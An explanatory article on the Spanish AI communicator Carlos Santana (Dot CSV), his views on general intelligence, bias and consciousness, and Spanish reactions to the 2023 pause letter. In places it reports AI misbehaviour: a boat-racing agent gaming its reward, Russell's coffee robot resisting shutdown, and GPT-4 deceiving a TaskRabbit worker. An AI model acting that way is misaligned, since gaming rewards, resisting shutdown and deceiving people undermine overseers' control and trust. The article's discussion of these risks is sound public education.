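# Carlos Santana Vega (Dot CSV) on artificial general intelligence, AI risk and the 2023 pause letter

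## Carlos Santana Vega, his channel and the debate he reports on

Carlos Santana Vega, born in Gran Canaria in 1992, is a Spanish teacher and science communicator who runs Dot CSV, a YouTube channel about artificial intelligence (AI). He started the channel in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, and more than 900,000 people now follow it. He explains the field in Spanish, although most of the debate about its dangers and how to control it is in English.

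Santana has degrees in computer engineering and business administration from the University of Las Palmas, followed by a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki, according to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV)*, Ximo Górriz's interview in the newspaper Castellón Plaza (October 2026). The channel's name is a pun on his initials and ".csv" (read aloud in English as "dot CSV"), the ending of files in which data analysts often keep tables. In May 2022 he told Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers, that he had thought of such a channel some years earlier, dropped the idea, and returned to it in the summer of 2017, when interest in AI was rising. His profile still states the purpose he gave the channel then, to explain AI "so that you understand how the next industrial revolution works". He thus assumes that AI will matter a great deal, but leaves open whether the change will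 be good.

His videos cover new developments and explain the methods behind them, sometimes in enough detail for viewers to program the methods themselves. Two examples from the 2022 interview show how he explains technical ideas. He compared generative adversarial networks, then a leading way of making artificial images, to a forger and a police officer. One network, the forger, produces images, and the other, the officer, tries to tell them from real ones. Whenever one gets better, the other has to improve too. He introduced derivatives by asking how much a pupil's final mark would rise with one more hour of mathematics a day. Derivatives answer that sort of question, and training uses them to work out how to adjust a model so that its decisions improve.

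He also gives talks and appears on other people's programmes. In November 2026 he gave a talk in Murcia, "The future of AI: beyond the hype", to more than 300 students and professionals, according to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (University of Murcia, 2026). This work explains the field to the public. It is not safety research, which includes testing whether models deceive their users and designing ways to keep control of them. His opinions on risk are therefore better evidence of what a large Spanish-speaking audience hears than of how big the risk is.

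### The terms

*Narrow AI* performs well only on the task its makers trained it to do. Santana's example in 2022 was a program that sorts pictures of dogs and cats but cannot do the same for dragons and dinosaurs. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. A single AGI system could learn to keep a firm's accounts, then learn Finnish, then plan a chemistry experiment. Santana used the older name "strong AI" (*IA fuerte*) and took the human brain as his model of versatility. Current language models don't fit neatly under either term, since a single model translates, writes programs and drafts letters.

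Definitions of AGI differ, and some disagreements about how near it is are really about the definition. Movia (2023), in *A hombros de ¿delirantes?*, quotes a more demanding definition, under which AGI is AI that surpasses human ability at most tasks with economic value. OpenAI's charter uses nearly the same wording. This definition is more demanding because it requires AI to beat people at most paid work, not just match them, but it leaves out every ability that nobody pays for.

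*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished, yet it outscored human players. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the researchers had rewarded the program for scoring points when they wanted it to finish the race.

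*Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, worries less about robots than about software deep inside finance, supply chains and government. *What if AI spirals out of control?*, Fundación Bankinter's account of a talk by Avin, includes a summary that the foundation labels as AI-generated and calls such systems "systemically irreplaceable". If food deliveries and payments depended on a system whose goals had drifted from those of the people it serves, those people might see the problem but be unable to switch the system off.

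*Societal risk* covers harm to people and institutions short of that, such as bias, disinformation, lost jobs and dependence on machines. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot suffers this kind of harm. Lists of AI risks often include both kinds. Carmona (2023), in *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, summarises a *New York Times* article in which the reporter Cade Metz described disinformation as the most immediate danger, followed by job losses and, in the longer run, a loss of control.

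### Three positions in the English-language debate

The *loss-of-control position* is that AI may escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it most starkly in a March 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has worked on alignment since 2001. Nakagawa (2023) reports that Yudkowsky considers human extinction the "most obvious" result under present circumstances and with present ignorance.

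The reasoning behind the position has three steps. First, developers train large models instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot simply set or read off a model's aims. Second, a system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Third, a system far more capable than people could act on such reasons successfully, and people might not get a second try.

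The boat in the lagoon is a simplified example of the first step. The last step is the hard one to test, because a full test would be the disaster itself. Respected people still take it seriously. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) quotes the warning, which it links to Russell, that AI's success could be the ruin of the human race. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern neural networks, have given similar warnings to Spanish-speaking audiences in interviews with the presenters Gustavo Entrala and Jon Hernández. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, a commentary on those interviews, stresses that the two men are builders of the technology and not outside critics. That is a reason to listen to them, but it does not settle whether they are right, because other builders disagree.

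A second group of critics takes what can be called the *present-harms position*, that the damage AI does now, and the power it gives to a few companies, matter more than a hypothetical takeover. The writer Evgeny Morozov argued for it in a *New York Times* essay in June 2023. *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary published under the same title by UNAM, Mexico's national university, gives the essay's starting point, that AGI does not exist yet but ChatGPT's growing abilities have made people suspect it is close. Morozov criticized the faith that private companies will solve social problems by building AGI. He argued that this faith does harm whether or not AGI ever comes, because it shifts public tasks to firms that answer to investors.

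Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, came to a similar conclusion in their reply to the pause letter, the March 2023 appeal to halt the training of the largest models for six months. They wrote that misinformation, work and safety are all real concerns, but "not in the way the letter implies". For instance, they worried less about machines taking every job than about companies gaining power over workers. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues in a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that none of this is inevitable, because technology reflects deliberate choices about what to build and who gains from it.

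The main advantage of this position is that people can check its evidence today, for example by counting lost commissions or auditing a biased system. But evidence of present harms does not show that later dangers are small, and a person can consistently fear both. The real disagreement between the two camps is over whether talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI is already hurting.

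The *sceptical position* goes further and holds that the dangers of advanced AI are overstated. Yann LeCun, another founder of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which evolved in animals that compete for survival and mates. AI did not evolve, they said, and will not have that wish unless somebody builds it in. The obvious reply is Russell's coffee robot, which needs no instinct to resist being switched off, only a task and enough understanding to see that being switched off would prevent it from completing the task. The disagreement is therefore about whether the drive for survival and power comes from natural selection or from the pursuit of goals itself.

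Other sceptical arguments depend more on when they were made. UNAM's *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'* records that when leading figures in the industry signed a warning about extinction in May 2023, some sceptics answered that AI had barely developed far enough to threaten anyone's existence. That answer gets weaker as models become more capable, while LeCun and Zador's argument, right or wrong, does not. El Cronista's *Temer o no temer*, written when ChatGPT was less than six months old, attributes the fear of superintelligence to the habit of overrating whatever technology is in fashion, with virtual reality, voice assistants and blockchain as earlier cases. The comparison now looks weak, since by November 2026 the University of Murcia could describe AI as a tool of daily life, which blockchain has not become. The article argues more convincingly that promises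 that AI will end poverty and warnings that it will end civilisation both spread the belief that Silicon Valley is making something too powerful for ordinary people to understand. This is close to Morozov's view, and the sceptical and present-harms positions share a good deal of ground.

The most useful statements for working out where a speaker stands in this debate are about whether people could permanently lose control of advanced systems, or which dangers deserve attention first. Concern about biased software is little help, since Yudkowsky, Morozov and LeCun could all share it. Neither is excitement about rapid progress, which is common both among people who expect catastrophe and among people who expect abundance.

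### The record of Santana's views

Santana's own videos and posts, which are dated and in his own words, are the best evidence of what he thinks. They need careful reading, though, because as an explainer he spends much of his time presenting other people's ideas. Explaining an argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't mean he accepts it, and a video's title, written to attract clicks, may be bolder than anything he says in it.

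Printed interviews come next. They give his answers, though an editor has usually shortened and tidied them. In the 2022 interview with Jot Down Kids, an AI wrote one of the answers. Santana revealed this while talking about machines that would soon write text indistinguishable from a person's, when he invited the interviewer to go back to the third question. By the order of the questions, this is the passage on AI in everyday life, which covers voice assistants, translation programs and film recommendations. It was a neat demonstration six months before ChatGPT. Santana let the passage stand, so he presumably saw nothing badly wrong with it, but nobody should quote it as his. The rest of the interview is usable, with allowance for the young readers he had in mind.

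The 2026 interview has a different slant. Górriz spoke to him on the occasion of a live podcast recording for the fifteenth anniversary of Cuatroochenta, a technology company in Castellón. A gloomy tone was unlikely at a company anniversary, and the newspaper based its headline on his remark that AI will make technology friendlier and more accessible, but his full answers matter more than the choice of headline.

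Descriptions of events and podcasts are the weakest evidence of Santana's opinions, because other people wrote them. Górriz writes that Santana had been the first guest on the podcast of the same company, Cuatroochenta, five years earlier. The company's launch notice promised discussion of technology's opportunities and threats, with AI in business as an opening subject, but it named no guest and quoted nobody, so it isn't evidence of his opinions. The University of Murcia reports that he urged his listeners to separate current promises from the technology's real potential, but the wording is the press office's, and almost anyone in the debate would give the same advice.

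DaSCI, an Andalusian research institute, recorded the episode *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025) with Santana at a regional AI congress. Its notes list the topics as a possible investment bubble, the abilities that people may lose to AI, deepfakes and regulation. One item asks why the AI Act, the European Union's law that sets duties according to risk, has "become obsolete". The hosts' wording assumes that the law is obsolete, and only the recording can show whether Santana agreed.

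## What he has said about general intelligence, harms and alignment

### General intelligence and the pace of progress

In May 2022 Santana described strong AI to Jot Down Kids as a "much-desired goal" that people were working on. He said one human brain can learn over a lifetime to speak a language, prepare a meal and solve the day's Wordle, and that strong AI aims at the same versatility. He gave no date for it and mentioned no danger in building it, but little follows from the omission because the magazine had only asked him what the term meant. His word "desired" matters more, because the camps disagree about whether strong AI is desirable. Yudkowsky could accept Santana's definition and still want nobody to reach the goal. Morozov would probably ask who desires it, since the companies trying to build AGI would also own it.

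Santana used the brain as his standard for versatility, but he did not think that AI works like a brain. He said engineers took ideas such as neurons and attention from biology, much as aircraft designers took inspiration from birds, but aeroplanes fly quite differently from birds. People can use this difference to argue for opposite conclusions about risk, though Santana drew neither. LeCun and Zador's argument that machines lack an evolved urge to dominate depends on artificial minds being unlike animal ones. Those who fear a loss of control worry that, because of the same difference, experience with people is a poor guide to how such a mind will behave.

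By 2022, machines' progress with language had amazed him most. He had not expected them to master it so soon, but by his account they went within a year from getting tangled after five words to writing paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people. He looked forward to running any program by talking to it. For example, he would tell his video editing software to cut ten seconds or turn up track three.

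When asked in October 2026 how human intelligence was coping with AI, he told Górriz that people are impressive in many ways but poor at predicting the future. He said they adapt well and quickly make new things part of daily life. He thought people did not really notice how AI was developing or where it was leading. In his view, anyone who projected the pace of recent years over the next few would see that the world was going to change enormously.

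There is some tension in this, because extending a trend is also a way of predicting the future, and trends in technology do break. Airliners today, for example, fly no faster than those of the 1960s. But Santana had a reason to trust this trend more than most, because he had been wrong about language by expecting too little. One can also be confident that much will change without knowing what. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that whatever follows AGI is uncharted.

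Santana's view of the trend differs from that of sceptics who compared AI with blockchain. It is compatible with LeCun's position, since LeCun can accept that progress is rapid and still deny that machines will want power. It is also consistent with Santana's advice in his Murcia talk a month later to distinguish the promises of the moment from the technology's real potential, because companies can oversell this year's products while the public underrates what the next ten years will bring.

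Santana offered his remark about human adaptability as an observation about how people behave, not as a safety plan. How reassuring it is depends on the danger. People adapted to cars with seat belts, traffic lights and driving tests, often after accidents had shown the need for them. That works when the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky argues that with a system far more capable than people, the first serious accident could leave no chance to adapt. Critics concerned with present harms object that adapting costs money and the wrong people pay. A translator who has to retrain at fifty, for example, bears a cost that the company selling the chatbot does not.

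### Consciousness

The 2022 interviewer also asked whether a conscious AI would ever exist. Santana called it "quite improbable", though he added that AI had often surprised him. He said the field's spectacular progress was not bringing it closer to artificial consciousness, because intelligence and consciousness are very different things. Then he asked how anyone could tell if an AI did become conscious.

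A chess program illustrates the distinction. It finds strong moves, which takes a kind of intelligence, but few people think it feels anything when it loses its queen. Santana's closing question is harder. People infer that others are conscious partly from what they say and do, and partly because they have similar bodies and brains. A language model has no such body, and it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, love and boredom, so it could write convincingly about its feelings whether or not it had any.

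That question also weakens his own answer, because without a way to tell whether a machine is conscious, nobody can be very sure that recent progress has brought consciousness no closer. His "improbable" is best read as a judgement about how the systems of 2022 worked, and his reservation about surprises deserves to be taken seriously.

His answer about consciousness does not settle the question of existential risk. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from completing its task, and it would do so even without any inner life. Someone could therefore agree with Santana about consciousness and still agree with Yudkowsky about extinction.

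### Tasks that are hard to check

In November 2025 Santana was the guest on an episode of the DaSCI podcast that covered a possible limit on AI progress. According to the programme's notes, AI has to overcome "unverifiable problems", such as software architecture and creative writing, to keep improving. The argument is not attributed to Santana in the notes, but it bears directly on how near AGI might be.

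A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically. For example, a model can write a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. In training, developers let the model make many attempts, reward those that pass, and adjust the model to make similar attempts more likely. They use derivatives, which Santana explained to his young readers through exam marks, to work out which way to adjust it.

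This works even when the model is nearly always wrong. If each attempt at a harder theorem independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 200 passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The checker finds the correct proof with very little computation, and no mathematician has to read the failures.

A short story is different because no program can reliably pick out a good one, though two hundred drafts may well include one. Editors could read them all, but that would be slow and expensive, and they would disagree. Developers can instead train a second model to imitate readers' judgements and score the drafts quickly, but the first model then learns to write whatever the second scores highly. If the second model scores similes too highly, the stories fill up with similes. The boat circling in its lagoon went wrong in the same way, by raising its score without serving the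 intended purpose.

Software architecture, the way the parts of a large program fit together, can be partly checked. Automatic tests can show that the program works today, but developers may not learn whether the design was good until somebody has to change it a year later.

In 2022 Santana gave a history of the field that fits the argument. He traced the modern boom in AI to a contest, organised by the researcher Fei-Fei Li, in which programs classified images from a huge collection. A team using neural networks "pulverised" the others' results and revived interest in the approach. The task was checkable because each image had a label, so a computer could count the right answers.

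Developers can sometimes work around the lack of an automatic check, though. The language models that amazed Santana in 2022 learned largely by guessing the next word in text written by people. A computer can check each guess but not whether a whole paragraph is any good, yet the models learned to write good paragraphs. The lack of an automatic check may therefore slow progress without stopping it. It is hard to establish how much it slows progress, because a task without a clear right answer is hard to measure as well as to train on.

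Much of the work AGI would have to do is hard to check, such as teaching a class, negotiating a contract or deciding which product a firm should drop. If AI stayed mediocre at such work while it became superhuman at mathematics, sceptics about AGI would have a good case. The same difficulty is also a reason to worry about loss of control. Suppose a government asks a model for a thirty-year energy plan. The plan may be excellent, mistaken or written to please the minister, and no test will show which before building starts. When people cannot check a system's work, they cannot easily tell whether it is pursuing their goal. The DaSCI notes treat unverifiable problems as an obstacle to more capable AI, but these problems also make alignment harder.

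### Bias, attachment and dependence

Santana has explained bias in more detail than any other harm. In the 2022 interview he asked readers to imagine someone with twenty years' experience of chest surgery who saves a patient after a seven-hour operation. He worded the Spanish so that it didn't reveal whether the surgeon was a man or a woman, and he expected most readers to picture a man. AI picks up the same habits from the data people produce. Until shortly before the interview, he said, Google Translate had always put "he/she's a doctor" into the masculine and "he/she's a nurse" into the feminine. He added that such translations help the bias persist because people keep reading them.

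He proposed designing algorithms to be neutral and objective, "without any external influence", and testing how they affect people. The first proposal does not fit his own diagnosis. If the bias comes from the data, developers who add no influence of their own will pass it on. He described with approval Google's solution of offering both the masculine and the feminine version of "the doctor". Google sensibly intervened there by showing two answers where the data favoured one.

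This concern brings Santana close to the present-harms position, but he does not fully share it. In ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Nuria Oliver attacked the companies behind AI for abusive practices and said they had gathered unprecedented power and added to inequality. She also warned against "sensationalistic apocalypticism". Santana's example involves one of the largest of those companies, but he treated the bias as a fault that testing and a better design could fix. He did not ask whether so much of the world's translation should depend on one firm. He and Oliver do agree on the value of public education, which she called for in the same article and which is his profession.

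When the magazine asked him which films or series showed AI most believably, he picked *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, and "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a bereaved woman talks to an imitation of her dead partner. He said that their writers had not studied chatbots rigorously and that the voice assistants of the time worked rather badly, but that AI had advanced so fast that the fiction was coming true. He expected ever closer relationships between people and machines before long.

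Santana made that prediction six months before ChatGPT was released, and it was a good one. He did not say whether such relationships would be harmful. A lonely person may get real comfort from one. But the company that runs the companion can change its personality, raise the price or shut it down, which no company can do with an ordinary friend. The comfort and the risk don't depend on whether the machine is conscious, because people can become attached to it either way.

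In its notes for the 2025 podcast, DaSCI also asks which abilities AI will cause to waste away and which it will strengthen, "leading to a dependency that allows us to achieve more impactful results". This wording implies that dependence is partly good, and it often is. Most people depend on calculators for long division and are no worse off, and anyone who has forgotten the method can relearn it in an afternoon. But a country cannot recover as quickly from the kind of dependence that Fundación Bankinter says Avin warned of if it no longer employs anyone who knows how to do the work.

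Lost skills also make checking harder. An experienced programmer can often spot design problems that no automatic test would reveal. If programmers stop designing software themselves, fewer will develop that judgement, which matters most on the tasks that a computer cannot check.

### Deepfakes and the AI Act

The podcast also covered whether people will still be able to detect AI-made content, or whether open-source models make that "a lost battle". Santana's 2022 comparison of a forger and a police officer helps explain the pessimistic answer. Anybody who wants to make better deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people, can practise against a good public detector, as the forger does against the officer.

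Companies can put hidden marks in the images their models make, but people who run an open model on their own computers can remove the code that adds the mark. A more promising method is to prove which images are real. A camera can digitally sign a photograph when it takes it, and later changes to the file will break the signature. This would help a newspaper show that its pictures are authentic. It would be much less help to a teenager whose classmates share a fake photograph, since they may not care whether it is signed.

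According to the notes, generative AI has made the EU's AI Act obsolete. That claim fits the first draft better than the final law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and sorted AI systems largely by their use. The draft set strict duties for programs that rank job applicants and almost none for spam filters. That scheme suits narrow AI, but a general chatbot might be used both to rank applicants and to write a birthday poem. European legislators therefore added duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, before they adopted the law in 2024.

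The notes also mention the effect of regulatory uncertainty on innovation, compared with the United States and China. This is a separate and stronger complaint, because a small company can lose months working out what a rule requires even if the rule is up to date. But uncertainty is as much an argument for clearer rules as for fewer, and Morozov or Oliver could accept the complaint while still demanding that governments restrain the largest firms.

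### Extinction, loss of control and alignment

There is no known dated statement by Santana on human extinction, loss of control or alignment. The 2022 interviewer did not ask about these topics, so Santana's silence on them in that interview is not evidence that he dismissed them.

He came nearest when the magazine asked whether ethics mattered in developing AI. He called it fundamental and said that algorithms should respect people's rights and dignity. He added that, as with any disruptive technology, people have to pay attention to the threats as well as the opportunities. He quoted Spider-Man's line about great power and great responsibility, and said that this responsibility required well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone working in AI would accept. The negative consequences he had in mind were those he had just described when discussing bias.

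An ethical framework sets out what developers should want their systems to do, while alignment concerns whether the systems will do it. Yoshua Bengio said of alignment on the World Economic Forum's podcast that AIs "have goals that we did not put in". He compared training one to raising a tiger cub without knowing whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous. If he is right, every company could follow the framework Santana wanted and still end up with a dangerous system.

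In October 2026 Santana told Górriz that programmers once had to work out what makes a face recognisable and write down the rules, whereas machine learning finds the patterns in data. This is the technical fact behind Bengio's worry about a loss of control, but many people accept it without accepting the rest of the argument. LeCun, for example, helped to build such systems and thinks the fear of them is mistaken. Santana was explaining what machine learning is, which does not commit him to any view of where it leads.

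### Whether his views have changed

Two of Santana's remarks, from 2022 and 2026, don't show that he has grown more alarmed about AI, because they don't answer the same question. In 2022 he called strong AI a much-desired goal as part of a definition. In 2026, speaking about how people are coping with AI, he said that the world was about to change enormously and that people were not noticing. The later remark doesn't necessarily express alarm, since an enormous change can be welcome.

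His 2022 and 2026 interviews overlap on three points, and his answers agree on each. In both, he defined AI as a machine's ability to do things people associate with intelligence, and machine learning as the branch in which machines learn from data. The only difference is that by 2026 he found the term "machine learning" archaic, like "big data". In 2022 he hoped that people would control software with ordinary language, and in 2026 he expected AI to make technology friendlier and more accessible. He also admitted in 2022 that AI's progress in language had surprised him, and in 2026 he said that people in general predict badly.

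His only answer on consciousness is the one from 2022. Language models have improved so much since then that he may well have reconsidered, but no later answer shows whether he has. His call for ethical frameworks and the podcast's claim that the AI Act is obsolete do not show a change of view either, since a person can want firm rules and still think a particular law is out of date. The word "obsolete" also comes from the programme's notes.

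## The 2023 pause letter and the Spanish response

### What the signatories asked for

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Fortune (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) calls on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

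The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Laboratories could still sell and study GPT-4 and build smaller models, and the signatories wanted more work on making existing systems accurate, transparent and robust. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit how the laboratories applied the rules.

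The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, but they named nobody to verify it. If laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they did not specify which governments, under what law or for how long. Their requests for permanent measures were more specific and included new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes.

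The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign. The letter leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures, which is good evidence of widespread unease in 2023 but much weaker evidence that the signatories feared the same things.

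### The argument and the objections

The case for a pause assumes that the systems may be dangerous, that nobody is managing the race to build them, and that six months would be long enough to agree on shared safety rules.

The letter's signatories wrote that not even the creators of powerful AI systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all jobs and perhaps one day replace humanity. Óscar Cordón, professor of AI at the University of Granada, told El Mundo that worrying about superintelligence at that point was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

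The institute answered that no known law of nature rules out AGI, and that even if AGI was not near, people could still misuse existing systems. It gave two examples. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons. In a test before its release, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, into solving a CAPTCHA for it.

These examples show real dangers, but a pause on larger models would have prevented neither. The medicine model was far smaller than GPT-4, and GPT-4 itself would have stayed on sale. The better argument for the pause is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

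Few people disputed that companies were racing, but some doubted that they could stop. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told El Mundo that people would find ways around a moratorium. Others feared that rival countries would catch up.

The institute replied that very few organisations could train such models and that six months was too short for others to overtake them. It also suspected that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. Two companies that would both prefer a joint pause will keep training if each fears being the only one to stop. A public promise helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it, so it mattered that the signatories had not settled how to verify a pause. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is not obvious from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running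 an old one.

The third premise drew the most practical criticism. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, argued that nobody could work out how to govern AI in six months, since the European Union had already spent more than two years on the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the pause would create political will for the wider reforms.

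Russell made a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*. He said that people had misread the letter as a ban on research. He argued that a powerful technology had arrived without rules, that governments move slowly, and that a pause would give regulation time to catch up. But he described a pause on the "development and release" of more powerful models, while the letter asks only for a pause in training. Under the letter's wording, a company could have finished training a model in February 2023 and released it in May, although people would have had no more time to prepare for it.

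The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had called a halt to some experiments in July 1974, and about seven months later they agreed at the conference on rules for resuming them, although the official American guidelines took until June 1976. That timetable is encouraging, but a pause on AI may be harder to enforce. Most of those biologists depended on public grants that a government could withdraw, while the companies training the largest AI models had private investors who expected them to keep going.

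### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"

Oliver also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean when OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4. The signatories had not defined the phrase. The institute later suggested judging models by the total computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good guide to a model's power. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold.

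That answers only part of her complaint. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders would have had to estimate the figure the pause depended on. Computation also becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability as methods improve. Suppose the limit is 100 units of computation, and a new method then achieves the same ability with half as much. A run of 90 units is still allowed, but it produces a model that once would have needed 180 units.

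The idea nevertheless survives in the final AI Act, which imposes extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. By default, these duties apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. European legislators set a specific number, which can be changed later, whereas the signatories had only offered a comparison with GPT-4. The legislators used the number to decide which models need closer supervision, not to ban training above it.

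### Signatories and critics in Spain

Santana has no known dated statement on the letter from late March to June 2023, whether in a video, a livestream, a post on X or a press interview. He may well have discussed it, but he works mainly in video, which is harder to search than print. His opinion can't be inferred from other people's, particularly as Spanish-speaking researchers disagreed sharply.

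Ulises Cortés, who leads a research group on AI at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, signed the letter. He told El Mundo that it would soon be impossible to tell truth from falsehood, and that this would erode critical thinking and badly damage democracy. He asked readers to imagine a Spanish Elon Musk leaving a thousand cars around Madrid for anyone to drive, including children, without safety certificates or driving licences. He said the same thing was already happening on the internet.

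Carles Sierra, who directs the AI research institute of Spain's national research council (CSIC), worried about a kind of arms race between companies that had invested heavily and wanted their money back. In an agency report in El Mercurio de Antofagasta, he contrasted their monthly releases with the years of clinical trials a medicine must pass. He rejected the charge of catastrophism and wanted a worldwide code of conduct. "I don't agree with banning, but I do with regulating," he said.

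Both comparisons are about what reaches the public. Regulators let a drug company make new compounds in its laboratory and step in when it wants to test them on people or sell them. By the same reasoning, a company could train whatever it liked but would need approval before releasing it. A pause in training makes more sense to someone who fears that a model could do harm while still in the laboratory, by escaping or by deceiving its testers, but neither Cortés nor Sierra gave that reason.

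Pablo Jarillo-Herrero, a Spanish physicist at MIT, was also mainly concerned about disinformation. He recalled an earlier call for a moratorium on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which had been advancing faster than humanity could "digest". He doubted that humanity was good at containing dangerous inventions. Nuclear weapons at least need rare materials and complex equipment, he said, but anybody with a few computers can use AI. A few computers may be enough to use a model, but not to train one larger than GPT-4, which itself took thousands of specialised chips. A pause on training the largest models might therefore be enforceable, but it would do little about the hackers he worried about. He said that a six-month pause might help governments understand AI's possible harms and regulate its use, and that the leading companies could perhaps work out how to counter those harms.

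Oliver shared much of this concern about companies but thought the letter focused on the wrong problems. In her article for El País, republished by ELLIS Alicante, she traced the letter to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. She described the longtermist idea of progress as trillions of digital beings living in a simulation, and argued that it justifies neglecting poverty and inequality among people alive now. The problems she wanted to put first included the power of the companies, the use of personal data without consent, the low pay of workers who label data and the carbon footprint of large models.

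Her criticism of the priorities is partly justified, since the letter does not mention labellers' pay, privacy or carbon emissions. But she overstated it when she wrote that all the problems on her list were absent from the letter, because she listed untruthful, opaque and fragile systems, and the signatories had asked for accurate, transparent and robust ones. The letter does not mention digital descendants either, and Sierra and Cortés signed it for unrelated reasons. Even if longtermism inspired the institute, that would not show that a pause was a bad idea.

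Oliver and the signatories agreed on more than her tone suggests. She wrote that society had never collectively chosen the AI race, and they wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. The views of José Ignacio Latorre, the author of a book on ethics for machines, were even closer to Russell's. He told El Mundo that a brutal technological advance was reaching a society without the education or the laws to deal with it. But he wanted to speed up the law, rather than slow the technology until the law caught up, as Russell did. Latorre's plan doesn't require rival companies to stop together, but it depends on legislators moving much faster than they had with the AI Act.

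*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público* later examined how the Spanish press covered these arguments, using 2,705 articles published in six newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023. It warns that portraying AI as an abstract, uncontrollable force makes people lose sight of who is responsible for developing and regulating it. Oliver had made that point in her article. But the study also found speakers who played down the risks and tried to discredit anyone who warned of them, and Oliver's speculation about the institute's motives comes close to that.

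### A distraction, or too weak

Among English-language critics, Narayanan and Kapoor held the views closest to Oliver's. Their reply was titled "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks", according to Nexa (2023), the mailing list of an internet research centre in Turin. The signatories had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence, but the researchers who wrote it also objected to the letter. They wanted rules that hold companies to account for harm already happening. Coeckelbergh took the same side in the Spanish press and called the signatories "part of the problem".

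Yudkowsky objected for the opposite reason. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If he is right that nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, and that finding out could take decades, a six-month delay changes very little. But a short pause that companies might accept could show whether they could stop together, which any longer halt would require.

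The three Spanish signatories fit neither camp, because they gave reasons much like those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed the letter, but signed it alongside people who feared human extinction. They thought time to write rules was worth having whichever danger turned out to be greater. The critics feared that a letter about losing control of civilisation would set the wrong agenda for those rules, even if some of its requests were sensible.

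### No pause in 2023, and the calls of 2026

Fortune reported on 29 March 2023 that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented on the letter. Sierra believed that OpenAI was already working on a successor to GPT-4, but in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. This fell short of the pause the signatories wanted, because it bound no one else. No government imposed a moratorium, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI. That lends some support to Cordón's suspicion in April that companies behind the letter might be the ones losing the race, though it is not evidence about the academics who signed.

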